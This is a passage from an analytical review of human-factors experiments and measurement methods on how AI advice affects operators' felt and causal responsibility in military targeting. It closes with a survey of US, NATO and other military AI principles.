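The recommendations on the radar grid were balanced between attacking and holding fire, so any influence on the attack rate would tend to cancel out. The same research group avoided this problem in a later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. Cadets again played drone operators, but worked without AI in one block, with an aggressive AI in another and with a conservative AI in the third. The AIs' input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials.

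Felt responsibility fell with both AIs, which suggests that having an AI adviser is enough to lower it, even if the AI doesn't urge people to kill. Binding was stronger in the difficult trials than in the easy ones. This is compatible with the fall in felt responsibility, which came from comparing AI with no AI rather than difficult trials with easy ones. But it conflicts with the result from the radar grid, where moral difficulty was associated with weaker binding. The same researchers got these opposite results using similar tasks and similar participants, which makes binding a poor basis for judging a targeting screen.

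Operators may also have very little time. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. The scenarios involved enemies, civilians, allies and infrastructure. After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale from −100 to 100.

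| Condition | Average felt responsibility | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 | 0.25 |
| With AI | 69.1 | 0.25 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 | 0.18 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 | 0.18 |

The effect sizes make these differences look bigger than they are, because partial eta squared depends on how consistently people's ratings shift as well as how far. The six-point difference is only 3% of the 200-point scale, and the fall on the radar grid, from 84 to 59, is about 13%. In the morally difficult trials, the shorter deadline lowered ratings from 73.8 to 70.3.

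Participants attacked in 60% of the difficult trials, 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, and 2% of the trials where it clearly wasn't. Salatino and colleagues had predicted that a short deadline would make people rely more on the AI. They report no effect of the AI or the deadline on the attack rate, and no figures on how often participants agreed with the AI. They still suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure support their prediction. But the ratings were averaged over decisions made with and without the AI, and a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision made alone.

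Studies of other tasks provide better evidence on time pressure. When Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 seconds instead of 25 to assign unmanned vehicles to missions, they caught fewer of the automation's errors. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening task, a shorter deadline harmed performance whether or not people had automated advice.

The ratings are also ambiguous because participants gave them just after seeing a good or bad outcome. A rating could therefore reflect relief or regret as well as responsibility for the choice. If participants ran out of time, the experiment moved on to the next trial, so the ratings cover only decisions made in time.

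It is also unclear how difficult the difficult scenarios were. The supplement to a later preprint on the same subject, *Split-Second Decisions*, describes how officers helped select trials of the same three types. Five officers rated 128 situations and judged 55 of them morally demanding. Five others then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time, which the researchers took as confirmation that the scenarios were difficult. It could equally mean that four officers in five thought it right to hold fire. Scenarios that split experts evenly would be a safer choice for studying moral conflict.

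### When only one option is left

The Belgian tasks always left people free to attack or hold fire. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to felt responsibility when software removes options. They recruited 280 people online to oversee a delivery drone, not a weapon, and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of the proposed actions or reject them all.

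Every participant saw six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the AI never greyed out the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a bad outcome before they rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. The test statistic for the overall difference was 98.87, which gives an effect size of 0.36 (the statistic divided by the number of participants minus one), where 0 means no difference between the groups. Participants with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar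 in every group, so these participants did not simply shift the blame to the developer.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without lowering felt responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. However, no participant could have prevented the final crash, whether they had one option or six. Those with six still felt more responsible, so felt responsibility depended on how much choice people appeared to have. A contractor could therefore raise operators' responsibility ratings by adding buttons that make no difference, which would make it easier to blame those operators for failures they could not prevent. Faas and colleagues also warn against such pseudo-choices.

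Accuracy was similar with two, four or six options and higher with one, when participants could succeed by clicking the only active button. Removing options therefore improved performance only in the condition where participants felt least responsible.

The one-option group is only partly comparable to the Lavender officer, who could approve or reject a target. Rejecting every action left the drone in trouble, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting a target can save someone's life, so an analyst who can only approve or reject may still have a meaningful choice if they have the time and information to consider rejecting.

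### Advice that moved cadets and labels that didn't

A human adviser can also change someone's mind, so an experiment has to compare the two to show whether a machine's influence is unusual. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 American military cadets to work with either a humanoid robot or a human in the same advisory role. The adviser helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats during three months of command-and-control exercises.

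The cadets then answered a written dilemma about a war. They could sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, causing about 6 million deaths, or sacrifice all the civilians to save all the soldiers, causing about 4 million. They could also choose one of three compromises between these options. Each cadet answered once before any advice, once after written advice to minimise total deaths, and once after the same adviser gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths.

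| Adviser | Cadets | Changed after the first advice | Of those, changed again after the opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 41 | 20 | 18 |
| Human | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 62 | 30 | 28 |

Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people comply at first and then return to their own values. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers, 16 eventually returned to their original answers, which supports this reading. The researchers count the other 14 as having integrated the advice and made a lasting change.

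That second claim is doubtful, because there is hardly any sign that the first advice lasted. Of the 62 cadets, 20 ended with a different answer from their original one. Nineteen of those had moved towards protecting civilians, as the second piece of advice recommended, and one had moved towards minimising total deaths.

Even the rebound is hard to interpret, because every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order. Cadets would have moved back towards protecting civilians whether they were returning to their own values or following the latest advice. Reversing the order for half of the group would have helped separate these explanations. Cadets returning to their own values should have finished near their original answers in either order, whereas cadets following the latest advice should have finished closer to minimising total deaths if they heard that advice last.

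The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice. People sometimes change an answer because a researcher has asked the question again, and some of the 30 might have done so without an adviser. Repeated questioning can't explain every change, since all of the roughly 34 cadets who changed after the second piece of advice moved in the direction it recommended. But a no-advice group would have shown how much of the initial change was due to the advice. Another group could have read the same sentences without a named adviser, to test whether three months of working together mattered. One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA [the programme's name for the adviser] was".

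After the first advice, 49% of cadets advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human changed their answers, but the groups were too small to establish that the two were equally persuasive. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the robot being 25 percentage points less persuasive than the human to 27 points more persuasive.

Cadets' explanations also show why asking people whether they trust a machine may be a poor measure of its influence. Some rejected the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Fewer than 8% suggested they were just following the adviser. Most who changed their answers gave reasons of their own, such as the lower death toll. They may have found the argument convincing, or deferred first and justified it afterwards. The experiment did not measure felt responsibility, which might have helped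 to distinguish between these possibilities.

Advice can also have no visible effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken et al. tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Participants played a gunner controlling a remote weapon 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an actor approached the colleagues. Participants could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse.

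The actor carried a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others, and clothing and gender also varied. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Participants were to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed this rule and the law of war.

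The labels made no statistically significant difference to the number of correct decisions, whether they were right, wrong or absent. What the actor carried often did. In the higher-resolution version of the first set of clips, the estimated effect of the object was −1.72 (with the rifle coded as −1 and the camera as 1) and the intercept was 0.84. If the researchers used a standard logit model, the probability of a correct decision was

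P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.84 − 1.72x))

where x is the code for the object and the other variables are at their average. This gives about 93% for the rifle and 29% for the camera. By this estimate, most participants shot the person with the camera, so there was plenty of room for an accurate label to help.

The labels could have had an effect even though the difference was not significant. For the same clips, the estimate for correct labels was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so the data are consistent with a true effect of about 0.4 in either direction. An effect of that size would change accuracy by about ten percentage points on a decision that people get right half the time.

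Dobos and colleagues offer two plausible explanations. They had told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system. Both explanations suggest that the machine's influence depends on how hard it is to judge without it.

A different drone simulation supports that idea. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants ambiguous images and asked whether they contained enemies or civilians. An artificial agent then gave feedback that, unknown to participants, was random. They could reverse their answer before deciding whether to launch a missile. The researchers found that participants overtrusted the agent. Because the images were ambiguous, however, participants had less reason to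 rely on their own eyes than someone watching an actor walk past with a phone.

### Who should decide first?

Most proposals for human control let the machine choose and let a person overrule it. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, doubt that this works well, partly because of two experiments that some of them helped conduct. They do not describe the participants in either experiment as military personnel.

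In one experiment, participants watched the beginnings of recorded landings in a lunar lander game and predicted whether each craft would land safely or crash. They could earn more by predicting correctly. They were right about 68% of landings by a human expert but only 58% of those by an AI, and they took longer to predict the AI's landings. They did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. A supervisor who similarly overestimated their ability to predict an autonomous weapon might wrongly feel confident of stopping it in time.

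The other experiment used rescue and military dilemmas about where to send a drone. Under time pressure, participants had to weigh the expected number of people they could help against the probability of helping anyone at all. Some made the decision with a recommendation from an AI or a human expert, while others supervised the AI or human expert and could veto its choice. Trust was similar in both roles. Participants rated the AI higher than the human expert on trust but lower on moral responsibility. This shows that people may hand a decision to a machine without thinking that it can be responsible for it. Because the ratings concern the expert's responsibility, they do not show how much responsibility participants assigned to themselves.

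Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the person decides first and the AI warns or intervenes if it detects stress or a clear error. They imagine a drone carrying a bomb towards a sports stadium, which an operator must bring down somewhere in a city. An AI chooses a park because few people are there, without recognising that they are children at a kindergarten party. A hurried supervisor approves the choice and takes the blame. If the operator had chosen first, she might have looked at the park, seen the children and picked another site. If the AI had then recommended the park, she could have refused, and her responsibility would have been clearer.

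They have not tested this arrangement. The American cadets also recorded a judgment before they received any advice, and almost half then changed it. The operator in the example might also abandon a good decision when the AI objects, especially if she has only seconds to answer. If she can't override the AI's veto, she has less control than in the usual arrangement. Deciding first shows who made the original choice, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the AI's objection leads that person to drop it.

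### Why the results differ

The studies differ in participants, realism and outcome measures, so a disagreement in their results may not be a disagreement about AI.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar grid | 31 Belgian cadets | Coloured cells with known probabilities | Attacks, expected losses, binding, felt responsibility |
| Aggressive or conservative AI | Cadets | Simulated battlefield | Attacks, binding, felt responsibility |
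| Time limits | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | Scenarios with civilians, allies and infrastructure | Attacks, felt responsibility |
| Robot or human adviser | 62 American cadets | Three months of exercises, then a written dilemma | Moral judgments and explanations |
| AI labels | 81 Australian trainee officers | Filmed actors and a crosshair | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Delivery drone | 274 online participants | Flight videos | Accuracy, decision time, felt responsibility |

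The most obvious conflict is between the Australian experiment, where AI input made no detectable difference, and the Belgian ones, where it did. But the results may be compatible, because the most consistent Belgian result concerns felt responsibility, which the Australian researchers did not report. The Australian gunners might have felt less responsible when labels were on the screen, even though they shot the same people.

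The kind of input also varied. In the Australian study, a label identified an object and the gunner decided what to do. The robot gave explicit moral advice on a question with no agreed answer. The delivery-drone system made some choices impossible. The term "AI assistance" covers all of these, but there is no reason to expect them to affect people equally.

To detect automation bias, an experiment must also include some wrong advice. The radar system always recommended an option with the lowest expected loss, and the delivery-drone system always kept the right action available until the final flight, so neither experiment could show whether people would accept an avoidable error. The Australian labels were sometimes wrong and the feedback in the ambiguous-image task was random, so those experiments are more informative about overreliance, although their results were opposite.

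The findings on felt responsibility also conflict, though less obviously. Felt responsibility fell when a colour scale appeared on the radar grid, but among people overseeing the delivery drone it did not fall significantly until five of their six options had been removed. One possible reason is that each cadet used all three displays and rated each one. Cadets could therefore compare the displays, and a cadet who noticed the display changing may have guessed what the researchers expected. Each delivery-drone participant experienced only one version, so had nothing to compare it with.

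The delivery-drone study, with about 70 people in each group, could also easily have missed a fall as small as the one in the Belgian time-limit experiment. That six-point fall would be less than 0.2 points on the drone study's seven-point scale.

### Imaginary deaths and real operators

A simulation is most useful for comparing designs. If trained cadets rate their responsibility lower with one screen than with another, and the screens differ in only one feature, developers have a reason to examine that feature before anyone uses it to select targets. For the comparison to work, participants must take the task seriously enough to respond to the difference between the screens, but a coloured cell need not matter to them as much as a person would.

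An average of 59 on the radar grid does not mean that an analyst using recommendations in a war would rate her responsibility at 59, or that her rating would be lower than a colleague's by the same amount. The radar task left out much of what makes targeting morally hard. It had no civilians, so the dilemma was how many allied soldiers to risk. The cadets knew the exact probabilities, whereas an analyst may be unable to tell whether the man on the screen is a fighter.

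The written dilemma has the opposite problem. Its stakes were enormous, but no junior officer will choose between 4 million and 6 million deaths, and cadets could change their answer just by selecting another option. Many did, which shows that they were open to advice on an abstract question. A pilot who has refused a shot because of a child in the street may hold to that decision much more firmly.

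Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for operators. They are closer to operators than online volunteers are, since they have military training and some know the law of war. But the American cadets averaged 19 years old and the Belgian cadets in the radar task averaged 22, so few can have had years of experience with a targeting system. Caspar and colleagues found that even junior and senior cadets responded differently to orders on a measure of binding, so results from one career stage may not hold at another.

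The experiments were also short. A cadet made 45 decisions with each radar display, while the Lavender officer reported handling dozens of targets a day. Salatino and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people often failed to detect the errors of highly reliable automation. That kind of complacency may take longer than a laboratory session to develop. The Australian trainees, who had just heard that the labels could be wrong, might have treated them differently after a month in which nearly every label was right.

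Real deaths could change the results in either direction. Bandura's theory suggests that people have more need to shift responsibility when they would otherwise condemn themselves for the harm. Few people condemn themselves for simulated harm, so on that reasoning simulations would underestimate how much operators blame the machine. But operators also answer to commanders and courts, and may watch the aftermath on video. Those pressures could make them check more carefully and feel more responsible than cadets in a simulation. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

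## Can responsibility be measured from decisions and interviews?

The Belgian cadets gave one rating for each decision or block of decisions. A real targeting decision has several steps, and an operator may feel responsible at one step but not at the next. A careful interview might show where the feeling changes, and records of decisions might show whether the operator affected the result.

### An interview, step by step

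The critical decision method is an interview from human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. The interviewer chooses one real incident, builds a timeline with someone who was there, marks the points at which that person made a decision, and asks set questions, called probes, about each point. Devitt proposes three new groups of probes:

- **Responsibility:** The interviewer asks at which points the person did and did not feel responsible, and "How did you determine who or what system was responsible at various decision points?"
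- **Agency and autonomy:** The interviewer asks when the person felt free to apply their own considerations and precisely when that freedom ended.
- **Capability:** The interviewer asks when the person felt able to make the decision, including whether they had the skills and knowledge for it.

Each group also asks which features of the process affected the feeling. Suppose, as an invented example, that software flags a van as carrying rockets, and an analyst on the night shift later answers the probes like this:

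| Decision point | Responsibility | Agency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10, she takes the van from the queue | "None yet. It came up on my screen." | "I had to take the next one." | "I didn't know why it was flagged." |
| 02:12, she asks for five minutes to check a second feed and gets one | "Mine, because I had the doubt." | "None. The clock decided." | "I know how to check. I needed time." |
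| 02:13, she approves the strike | "Mine. I pressed it." | "I could have refused, on paper." | "Not for this one." |
| 02:20, she sees a child and calls for an abort | "Entirely mine." | "Completely free." | "I knew exactly whom to call." |

If the analyst gave a single rating of felt responsibility for the whole night, it would probably be high and would not show what happened at 02:12. The analyst felt responsible then but not free, which is closer to moral distress than to disengagement. The likely remedy is a longer time limit rather than ethics training.

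Devitt recommends using the probes before a system enters service, but presents them as a proposal, without results from operators. Researchers would first need to know whether two people would classify the same transcript the same way. "It came up on my screen" might be an accurate description of the analyst's job or an excuse. Hindsight is another problem, because she might remember her 02:13 approval differently if the abort had failed. A trial could run the same exercise with two groups, tell one that the strike killed a child and the other that it didn't, and compare what they say about the moments before the strike.

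The probes also cover feelings, but Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are about facts, and an analyst can mistakenly feel capable. Devitt therefore recommends combining the interview with tests of situation awareness, which check what operators know.

### Testing what the operator knows

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. Devitt names SAGAT, SPAM and SART as established tests of situation awareness.

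SAGAT uses freeze probes, in which the researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how many people are in the yard, whether the van is a threat, and where it will be in two minutes. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record. SPAM asks similar questions while the task continues with the screens on, and includes the time taken to answer in the measure. In both methods, the questions interrupt the work and can teach people what to look for. For example, an analyst just asked how many children were in a yard will probably look for children in the next one.

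SART is a self-rating that people complete after the task. In its short form they rate, from 1 to 7, how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they could supply (S) and how well they understood the situation (U). The score is

A = U − (D − S)

Self-ratings are limited because people don't know what they have missed. Suppose one analyst overlooks the second video feed, finds the case easy and gives ratings of U = 6, D = 2 and S = 5, for a score of 9. A colleague opens the feed, sees children and realises that the software may be wrong. He gives ratings of U = 4, D = 6 and S = 6, for a score of 4, so the analyst who missed the children appears to have better awareness.

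Even a perfect test would measure only knowledge, one of Devitt's three conditions for moral responsibility. It would not measure moral concern, because someone who wanted to kill civilians would also need excellent situation awareness. Devitt suggests that a morally disengaged operator might perceive the situation without interpreting what it means. That seems right for an operator who has stopped paying attention, but not for one who has dehumanised the people on the screen. Such an operator could correctly count the children and predict that they will still be there when the missile lands, without caring about them.

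### The share that automation does not explain

A different approach ignores what operators know or say and looks at what they change. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, the person's own contribution to the outcome. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a decision X,

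H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is how often each option occurs. Entropy is 1 bit if an analyst approves half of all strikes and 0 if she approves all of them. If Y is the software's recommendation and the analyst has the final word, her responsibility score is

R = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left about her decision once the recommendation is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The score runs from 0, when the recommendation completely determines her decision, to 1, when the two are statistically independent.

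The 2018 paper is the better source for the formula, because two later papers by the same researchers misprint the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the recommendation once the decision is known. If the software recommends a strike in half of all cases, and an analyst approves a fifth of those strikes and no others, the correct formula gives 0.77. The misprint gives 1.90, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1.

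In a simpler case, the software recommends "strike" and "hold fire" equally often, and an analyst departs from 10% of each kind of recommendation. Her decisions are then also evenly divided, so H(X) = 1, and

R = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

An analyst who never departs from the recommendation scores 0, while one who changes 10% of the outcomes scores 0.47. That score doesn't mean that 47% of the outcomes were her doing. Entropy rises steeply as the departure rate increases from zero, so even a 1% rate would give a score of 0.08.

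The formula takes no account of why an analyst departs. Imagine 200 recommendations, half of each kind, of which 10 of each kind are wrong:

| Analyst | Departures | Correct decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every feed and overrules only the errors | 20 | 200 | 0.47 |
| Overrules 10 of each kind at random | 20 | About 164 | 0.47 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 200 | 20 | 0 |

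The careful analyst and the random analyst get the same score, although the careful one corrects every error and the random one overturns about 18 good recommendations while correcting 2 bad ones. The contrary analyst scores 0 because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision.

The choice of cases can also make the score meaningless. The officer who described approving Lavender's targets saw people the software had already selected. If a researcher included only those cases, Y would never vary and so could not explain any variation in X. An officer who approved everyone would have an undefined score of 0/0, while one who rejected a single name in a thousand would score 1, the maximum. The researcher would also need cases the software had passed over, or its numerical rating of each person.

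Douer and Meyer used the model to calculate how much a rational operator would contribute to the decisions of an autonomous weapon. If the machine's ability to tell targets from non-targets was more than twice the operator's, and both valued the outcomes in the same way, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%. The result was the same whether the weapon needed permission to fire or fired unless the operator stopped it, because the model does not include time. These arrangements would differ for a real supervisor with half a second to intervene.

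Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person formally in charge may have almost no influence. This is a strong argument against treating the rule as sufficient, but it doesn't show that an operator with a low score is failing or has nothing to answer for. If the software makes no mistakes for a month, an analyst who checks every feed and agrees each time scores 0, and so does a colleague who never looks. Only the first would have caught an error, but their decisions that month are identical.

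### Does the calculated share match the felt one?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. In a task that imitated factory quality control, students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was faulty, with help from a red or green light. The light came from a weak system, which classified about 69% of items correctly, or a strong one, which classified about 87% correctly. The researchers made the students' own task similarly hard or easy by changing how much the heights of faulty and intact items overlapped.

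Sixty students took part in the first experiment. In the second, 30 students did the hard task with two strong systems. One of these systems caught nearly every faulty item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The calculated figure is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person, and the measured figure comes from the students' decisions.

| Student's own task | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
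|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The students with the hard task and the strong system interfered far more than they should have. They would have distinguished faulty items from intact ones better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Their measured responsibility was well above the ideal because they overestimated themselves, so a higher responsibility score can reflect worse decisions.

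A targeting program set to miss as few fighters as possible will also falsely flag many civilians, so a careful analyst will often have to overrule it. Her score would go up because of how the developers set the program, even if her conscientiousness had not changed.

Measured and felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 across six group averages, so it is little help in judging whether the score would identify an individual who felt unusually responsible. The students' sense of their contribution also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed.

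A more serious difficulty is that none of the three questions Douer and Meyer used to measure "subjective responsibility" asked whether students felt answerable for a mistake. They asked whether students had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without the system. Only a separate question used the word "responsible", asking whether "a human" who worked with this system remained responsible for the process. Students with the hard task and the strong system gave that an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if people think someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

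Douer and Meyer conclude that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own. However, they normalised the averages first, which removes any difference in level, so the comparison shows only that both sets of ratings followed the same pattern. The experiments therefore provide reasonable evidence that people notice how much they rely on a machine, but little evidence about how responsible operators would feel for a death.

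### Judging one decision

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case of low calculated responsibility and heavy blame at a dairy in Israel. A sensor signaled when a milk container was empty and ready for cleaning, and its alerts were right 99.975% of the time. If an alert was wrong and the operator obeyed it, detergent ruined the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a container that really was empty cost about 750 shekels in lost production. Because false alerts were rare, the best policy was to obey every alert, even when the operator suspected an error. Under that policy, the alert completely determined the operator's action, so the operator's calculated responsibility was zero.

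The researchers asked five people with different jobs at a dairy to judge a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and production worker all put the responsibility at or near the maximum.

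Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain conduct by a person's character and overlook the situation. But the four may have been judging whether the operator had done his duty rather than his causal contribution. They also argued, reasonably, that he could have called the shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation compared obeying the alert only with a 15-minute inspection, so it did not test whether a quick call would have been worthwhile.

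An average over thousands of alerts also can't settle who was responsible for one of them, as Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge. For single events they propose two other measures. One compares three estimates of the probability that a target is real: one from the system's information alone (s), one from the person's own observations alone (h), and one that combines both correctly (c). If D is the distance between two estimates, the person's share of the information is

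D(c,s) / (D(c,s) + D(c,h))

In their example, a system flags a signal. The flag alone implies a 72% chance that the signal is real, the person's own observation suggests 1%, and combining the two correctly gives 8%. This is much closer to the person's estimate than to the system's, so the person's share is 79%. The person rejects the signal, which turns out to have been real.

The other measure is how reasonable the choice was. The score is e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of the chosen action and U* is that of the best available action. Rejecting the signal had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4, so rejecting it scores 1 (fully reasonable) despite the bad outcome. This is an advantage over judging operators by results, and it would help the analyst who checked everything and approved a wrong address.

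Two features of the reasonableness score limit its use in targeting. First, it depends on the units used for the values. Accepting the signal scores almost 0 in the example, but if every value were a hundred times smaller, the same choice would score e^(−0.16), or 0.85. Whoever put a number on a civilian's death would therefore largely determine which approvals looked reasonable. Second, the score takes as given the information the person had at the time, so it leaves out any fault in failing to look for more. An analyst who never opened the second feed could score 1 for approving a strike on a house with children in the yard, because nothing she had looked at suggested children.

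### Reading the system's logs

Targeting software could record when an analyst opened a case, which feeds she viewed and what she decided. These records would be easy to collect and would not depend on her memory. They could also reveal automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of automation in personnel selection, names diffusion of responsibility as one possible cause of this bias. But a log would show only behaviour, and each kind of entry has several explanations.

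Time spent on a decision is the easiest measure to misread. A five-second approval can look careless even if the analyst watched the same house for an hour on her previous shift. Eight minutes might mean close study, a slow connection or an unrelated conversation. Comparing an analyst's times across cases would be more informative. If she spends 20 seconds on both an empty warehouse and a crowded apartment block, an interviewer should ask her why.

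A log can show that an analyst opened a video feed, but not that she watched it. She may also have seen the footage on a colleague's screen without opening the feed herself. If the software opens the feed automatically, the log entry isn't evidence of anything she did. Analysts who know that supervisors count clicks may also click more.

An override rate of 2% could be excellent if the software is wrong in 2% of cases, and dangerous if it is wrong in 20%. Ignoring a warning isn't necessarily negligent either. Douer and Meyer describe how UBS failed to act on a warning from its risk systems before a trader's unauthorised deals cost it more than $2 billion in 2011. The size of the loss can't show whether staff should have acted on that warning, because that depends partly on how many false warnings they had received.

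Aborted attacks are an unreliable measure of moral engagement. An operator may stop an attack out of moral concern, but the cause may also be cloud, a lost signal or a commander's order. An analyst with no aborts may have rejected doubtful targets earlier. Aborts are also likely to be too rare for comparing individuals.

### Planting errors in exercises

These ambiguities would be much smaller if researchers knew the right answers. They may never learn who was in the building in a live operation, but in an exercise they can write the cases themselves and plant errors, such as a camera labeled as a rifle or a recommendation that doesn't account for a school bus on the second feed. They can then count how many errors an analyst catches and how many correct recommendations she rejects. These counts would distinguish the careful analyst from the random one in the earlier table, who had identical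 responsibility scores.

Planted errors must be detectable from the analyst's desk. Otherwise, the exercise would penalise people for trusting an address they could not have checked. There must also be enough errors to estimate each analyst's detection rate. If an analyst catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But if errors are frequent, analysts will become suspicious and check more than they would at work. At a realistic error rate of 1%, 20 errors would require 2,000 cases, or 40 days at 50 cases a day. Pooling results from many analysts would take less time, but it would evaluate the screen or the unit rather than the individual.

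Catching errors shows vigilance, which may not come from moral concern. Researchers could get closer to measuring moral concern by planting pairs of errors that are equally easy to see, only one of which puts somebody at risk. For example, the software might overlook a child beside a truck in one case and a crate of the same size in the other. An analyst who catches both equally often may simply be thorough. One who catches the child more often is at least paying extra attention to people, although she may be doing so because the rules of engagement require it. Researchers could ask her about her reasons in an interview straight after the exercise, using Devitt's probes, and compare her answers with what was on the screen.

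## Do military AI principles cover the operator's moral state?

Exercises with planted errors and follow-up interviews take time, and an armed force is unlikely to run them unless required to. The published principles for military AI are the obvious place for such a requirement. They mostly set standards for reliable, understandable systems and for human judgment over the use of force. A system could meet all of these standards while its operator feels no moral concern or is overwhelmed by moral distress.

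### What the texts ask for

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised in January 2023. It is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing office, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". SOFREP's *DoD on killer AI robots* notes that the directive now includes the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and for personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

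The directive's wording may change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This suggests that the phrase has support in Congress, even if the update drops it.

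The memorandum and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 both prioritize faster adoption. The memorandum requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not mention operators' wellbeing, moral injury or felt responsibility. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. Those duties protect American citizens from misuse of AI but do not address how approving strikes affects an analyst.

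The directive might not cover that analyst either, because it governs weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require redefining the term. Until the definition changes, the rule on human judgment applies more clearly to the supervisor of an autonomous weapon than to the user of a decision-support system such as Maven.

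Outside the United States, the main texts are these:

| Text | Status | What it asks concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | Political commitment by members | "Clear human responsibility" and "appropriately understandable" applications |
| British defence AI principles (2022) | Ministry of Defence policy | Assessment of a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life |
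| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Not legally binding | Training that helps users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No agreed instrument | Earlier drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

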